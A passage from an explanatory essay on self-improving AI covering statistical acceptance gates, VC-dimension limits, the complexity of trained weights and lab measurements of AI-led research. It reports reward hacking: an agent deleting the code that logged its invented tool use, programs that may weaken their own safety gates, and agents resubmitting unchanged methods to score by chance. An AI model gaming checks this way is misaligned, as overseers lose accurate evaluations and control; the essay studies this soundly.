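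After only two changes, one agent got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, although its instructions told it to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool use, but the detector could no longer find it. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, because such cheating was more common when they could see it. More trials wouldn't have helped, since the agent would have passed every one for the same wrong reason. The researchers discovered this by looking at what the change did, which required some explanation as well as a score.

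### Controlling the risk over many changes

The more changes to itself a system tests, the more likely it is to accept one that only looked good. If it tests each change at the usual 5 percent error rate, and the first hundred are all worthless, it has a 99.4 percent chance of accepting at least one. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, keep this risk low by setting a fixed limit on the total chance of error across all the changes the system ever tests.

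Suppose the budget is 5 percent. The kth candidate gets an allowance of

0.05 / (k(k + 1))

which is 2.5 percent for the first candidate, 0.83 percent for the second and 0.42 percent for the third. The allowances add up to 5 percent even if the series never ends. The system accepts a candidate only if the test's chance of approving a worthless change is within the allowance. The probability that it will ever accept a change that isn't an improvement is then at most 5 percent, however many candidates it tries. The proof simply adds up the allowances, and works even if each candidate depends on everything that happened before.

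The guarantee has several conditions:

- The system must choose the candidate before it collects the data for the final test.
- The test must measure the same quantity throughout, on cases drawn from the same source.
- The candidate must not be able to change the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much error the system has spent.

The guarantee also covers only the average score on the chosen measure, so a change that raises the average can still make some important cases worse. And it doesn't ensure that the system will find any improvements, since a system that rejects every change would satisfy it.

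Wu and colleagues tried the method on a simple task, in which a program adjusted how finely it divided up a numerical calculation. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When the program accepted any change that looked better on eight sampled problems, it accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5 percent of the runs.

The main drawback is the amount of testing required. With one simple version of the test, a first candidate that is five percentage points better needs about 9,500 comparisons to have a 90 percent chance of acceptance. The hundredth candidate has a much smaller error allowance but needs only about twice as many. A first candidate that is only one point better needs about 236,000. Better tests can reduce these figures, but the Darwin Gödel Machine used at most 200 tasks per agent on SWE-bench, which is too few to confirm most of its individual changes.

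### A limit on the successor's capacity

Tests can also mislead when the successor is very flexible. Suppose a program learns from examples which lifts need repair, using only each lift's age. It draws a curve and answers yes wherever the curve is above zero. A straight line can only separate younger lifts from older ones, but a degree-nine polynomial can match any answers for ten lifts of different ages, including answers chosen by coin flips. With the polynomial, a perfect score on those ten lifts is therefore no evidence that the program has learned anything.

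Learning theorists measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The VC dimension of a set of predictors is the largest number of examples to which its predictors can give every possible pattern of yes and no answers. It is two for straight lines in this example and ten for polynomials of degree nine.

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) apply this measure to programs that change how they learn. A program might raise the degree of its polynomial whenever this improves its fit to the examples it has seen. Each step looks like progress, but if nothing stops it, the program will eventually be able to fit anything. They call this the utility-learning tension, because changes that raise the program's measured success can destroy its ability to learn from evidence.

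Their main theorem concerns the set of all predictors that the program could reach by changing itself. If the VC dimension of this set is finite, some fixed number of examples is enough for the program to get close to the best predictor in the set with high probability, whatever source the examples come from. If the dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every source. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from one unchanging source.

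Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose two gates to keep a program safe. A change passes the first only if it reduces errors on separate validation examples by a set margin, and the second only if the new predictors belong to a set of limited VC dimension that the designers fixed in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least some amount τ. Improvement must also end. If the program starts with an error rate of 30 percent, the best predictor in the set has 10 percent, and τ is one percentage point, the program can accept at most 20 changes.

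This limit applies to the set of possible successors, not to the complexity of any one of them. A single predictor, however long its code, has a VC dimension of zero, because it gives only one pattern of answers. One way to limit the VC dimension of a set of programs is to limit their length. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ programs of up to a million bits, so they can't produce every pattern of answers for 1,000,001 examples, and their VC dimension is at most a million. A program of a thousand bits could therefore work towards a successor a thousand times as long without leaving the permitted set.

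However, with a set that large, the guarantee would require roughly ten billion validation examples, ignoring a constant factor, to estimate every predictor's error rate to within one percentage point. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that modern neural networks often learn well from far fewer examples than such worst-case results require, so a program that passes the limit loses the guarantee but may still learn.

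*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same argument to safety training, in which people correct a system's behaviour on a limited number of examples. If the system can keep enlarging the set of things it might become, those corrections may stop carrying over to new situations. A cap could help prevent this, but only if the system can't remove it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin warn that a program that optimizes its score may have an incentive to weaken its own gates, so somebody has to protect the gates from the program or make every change to them pass the same tests.

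## How much do current AI systems understand of the successors they help to build?

When a language model helps to build the next one, it works mainly on the recipe, which consists of the code that runs the training, the data, and the objectives that score the network's answers as it learns. Training then turns the recipe into the finished network, a file of weights that the model rarely works on directly.

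A system can understand the recipe for training a successor far better than the successor itself. Suppose a model notices that a training program loads every tenth document twice. It can trace the fault to a line of code, explain why the line wastes computing time, correct it, and check the correction by counting the documents. It then has a description, an explanation and good assurance, but no idea what the successor's weights will be. After training, the model can also have a full description of the successor, but the interpretability methods described earlier would give it only a partial explanation.

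Developers can roughly forecast a new network's overall ability, though nobody can foresee all of its answers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. A model's score rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it, and their estimate implies that each doubling of that computing power adds about 4.5 points. Developers can therefore expect a successor to be better before they know anything about how it will work.

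### How complex are a trillion weights?

Suppose a successor has a trillion 16-bit weights, which take up 2 terabytes. Their Kolmogorov complexity can't be much higher than that, but it may be far lower. Before training, the weights usually look like noise, but a small program can reproduce all 2 terabytes from a seed that might be 64 bits long.

If the training is deterministic, anyone with the code, the data and the seed can also reproduce the final weights exactly. By the earlier bound for programs that read input,

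K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(seed) + c

If the training code fills 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits, it is 0.0005 percent of the size of a 16-trillion-bit weights file, and the random seed adds almost nothing. So if the complexity of the weights is anywhere near the size of the file, nearly all of it must have come from the data.

The data can easily supply that much. If the network learns from 40 terabytes of text, and the best possible compression shrinks the text to an eighth of its size, the data have a complexity of 5 terabytes, so the file size is the tighter limit. If the network learns only from games against itself, as AlphaZero did, the code and the seed determine the data. A trillion weights could then have a complexity of little more than 80 million bits, though the file would be just as large.

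An AI that writes a recipe therefore doesn't have to contain or understand most of the information that ends up in its successor. It can also improve the successor a great deal while adding very little information of its own. For example, a rule that discards badly garbled web pages might take a few thousand bits to write down. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most progress in AI algorithms is really progress in data, including better filtering.

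Training on real hardware is often not deterministic, which complicates the bound. Chips round each sum, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which brings the total to 101 when added to 100. Chips that work in parallel may finish their sums in a different order each time, and training can amplify the small differences until two runs of the same recipe produce different weights.

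Reproducing one particular run would also require a record of how these additions turned out. The bound then has an extra term for that record. This term could in principle be very large, although the size of the file still limits the total. The extra complexity is mostly noise, which, like random bits in a comment, makes the file harder to describe without making the network better.

### What the laboratories' figures measure

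Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test of how well models can improve a training recipe. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

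These are the company's own figures. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns that it isn't a real-world training speedup. The comparison between models is more informative because they all start from the same code. To do well, a model needs some explanation of why the code is slow, or at least good guesses. Timing and correctness checks then show whether the new code is faster and still works. The task doesn't require understanding the small network that the code trains.

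Another of Anthropic's examples shows how much a system can work out by testing the parts of a training setup separately. A routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

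The company has also tried AI agents on a problem about the product, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score measures how much of the gap is closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. If the weak model scored 60 percent and the strong model 80, that would mean reaching 64.6 percent. Claude agents closed 97 percent of the gap, equivalent to reaching 79.4 percent, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing.

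The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. This is a risk of improving a network without an explanation of why the method works, since it is hard to tell which other networks the method will work on.

Anthropic published a broader figure in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" is one level below full autonomy on a scale from Epoch AI that starts at no AI involvement, and means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works fully autonomously.

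The company based the figure on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

The index measures how the company divides its work between people and AI, not how well either understands the models they build. Claude could lead a task by cleaning data, speeding up code or studying a network's internal features, and only the last requires much explanation of how the trained model works. If the ratings are accurate, a rise from 1 to 26 percent is strong evidence that people are delegating more of the work of building models, but little evidence that people or AI can explain more of what the trained weights do.

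### When nobody supplies a score

Faster code and a smaller performance gap are easy to measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that don't come with a score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

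One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a network that makes predictions from tables. The agents did all the engineering, including fixing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The graders still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

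The agents tended to give up on good ideas too early. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the network, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no internal signal would. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims. Both papers were bad, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The reviews therefore don't show that AI can judge research better than it can produce it.

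Both questions concern trained networks, so the failures fit the contrast between recipe and product. However, the agents failed mainly because they misjudged what evidence would settle a question, and that mistake would undermine research on recipes too. The study is also small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the problem wasn't specific to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

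Anthropic has some evidence that this kind of judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the models' suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. These results show that the models had become better at avoiding some human mistakes, but not that they were better at directing research.

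Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told the German magazine Der Spiegel that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). He called verification "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems". If a system can't determine whether its latest change was good, self-improvement may stop after one round.

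Anthropic's experience partly supports him. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website. Human review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, was more optimistic. He told Schlak that solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refining, and put the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within five. Clune has a financial interest in self-improving AI, since he helped to found a company that has raised more than $650 million to build it.

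### Is the feedback strong enough?

AI could also speed up its own development while people continue to choose the goals. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which makes researchers more productive, and they then find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues worked out when this loop would keep accelerating without more researchers or more computing power. In their model, three quantities multiplied together must exceed 1:

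- the growth in algorithmic efficiency for a given growth in research effort
- the growth in effective research effort for each extra point on the capabilities index
- the number of points gained for a given growth in algorithmic efficiency

They estimate the first at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5 by assuming that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equivalent increase in computing power. The second must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

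The actual gain seems to be lower than 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

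This calculation is very rough because it combines a survey about one model with another model's score. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would put the true return even further below the threshold. But they think the return has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their model also allows for growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until the other parts limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished network run faster. They expect it to help less with a network's basic architecture, where checking takes more.

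An AI can edit a training recipe in minutes, but training a large network can take weeks or months. Forethought shows that if every round of improvement takes at least some fixed amount of time, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvements are.

### Repairing a successor by method and test

Yang's verification gap is narrower when researchers already have good tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing benchmarks can measure. These include sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief) and making claims that a source doesn't support.

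For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on several benchmarks without showing the agent the test questions. The agents shared their findings and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on the benchmarks, so the agents had to improve on all of them to succeed. If a method closed half of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks but none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 33 percent, but the geometric mean would be zero. The agents also had to avoid significant losses in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

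For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never optimised. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

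The agents did not need to explain how the weights produced the bad behaviour. In 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy, the small model learned from its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique based on earlier research. The methods for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) did use a partial explanation, because they combined training with edits to an internal direction that earlier researchers had linked to refusal.

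In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet scored 156 on the Epoch index and the early Opus scored 158. Sonnet could write training data but couldn't change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one brought Opus to 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after full training.

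The winning solution had only about 2,400 training examples, which would fill about 10 megabytes at 4,000 characters each. Training a trillion-weight network on them might change every weight, but if the training is deterministic, they add at most about 80 million bits to the complexity of the weights. A small, readable addition to the recipe can therefore change the product's behaviour a great deal.

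This is good evidence against the claim that a system must understand a more capable successor to improve it. Sonnet had no explanation of Opus's weights and couldn't predict all its answers. But the gap between the two models was only two points, and the same audit guided the search and produced the final score. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

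Chen and colleagues found that agents in the main experiments also cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. The researchers warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might do more damage.

A test can also miss a problem when nobody is cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automated research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, especially on tasks where good work is hard to recognise. Developers would then be wrongly confident that a successor was safe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimise against if a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark. A successor could pass every audit in the search and still have such a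 failure.
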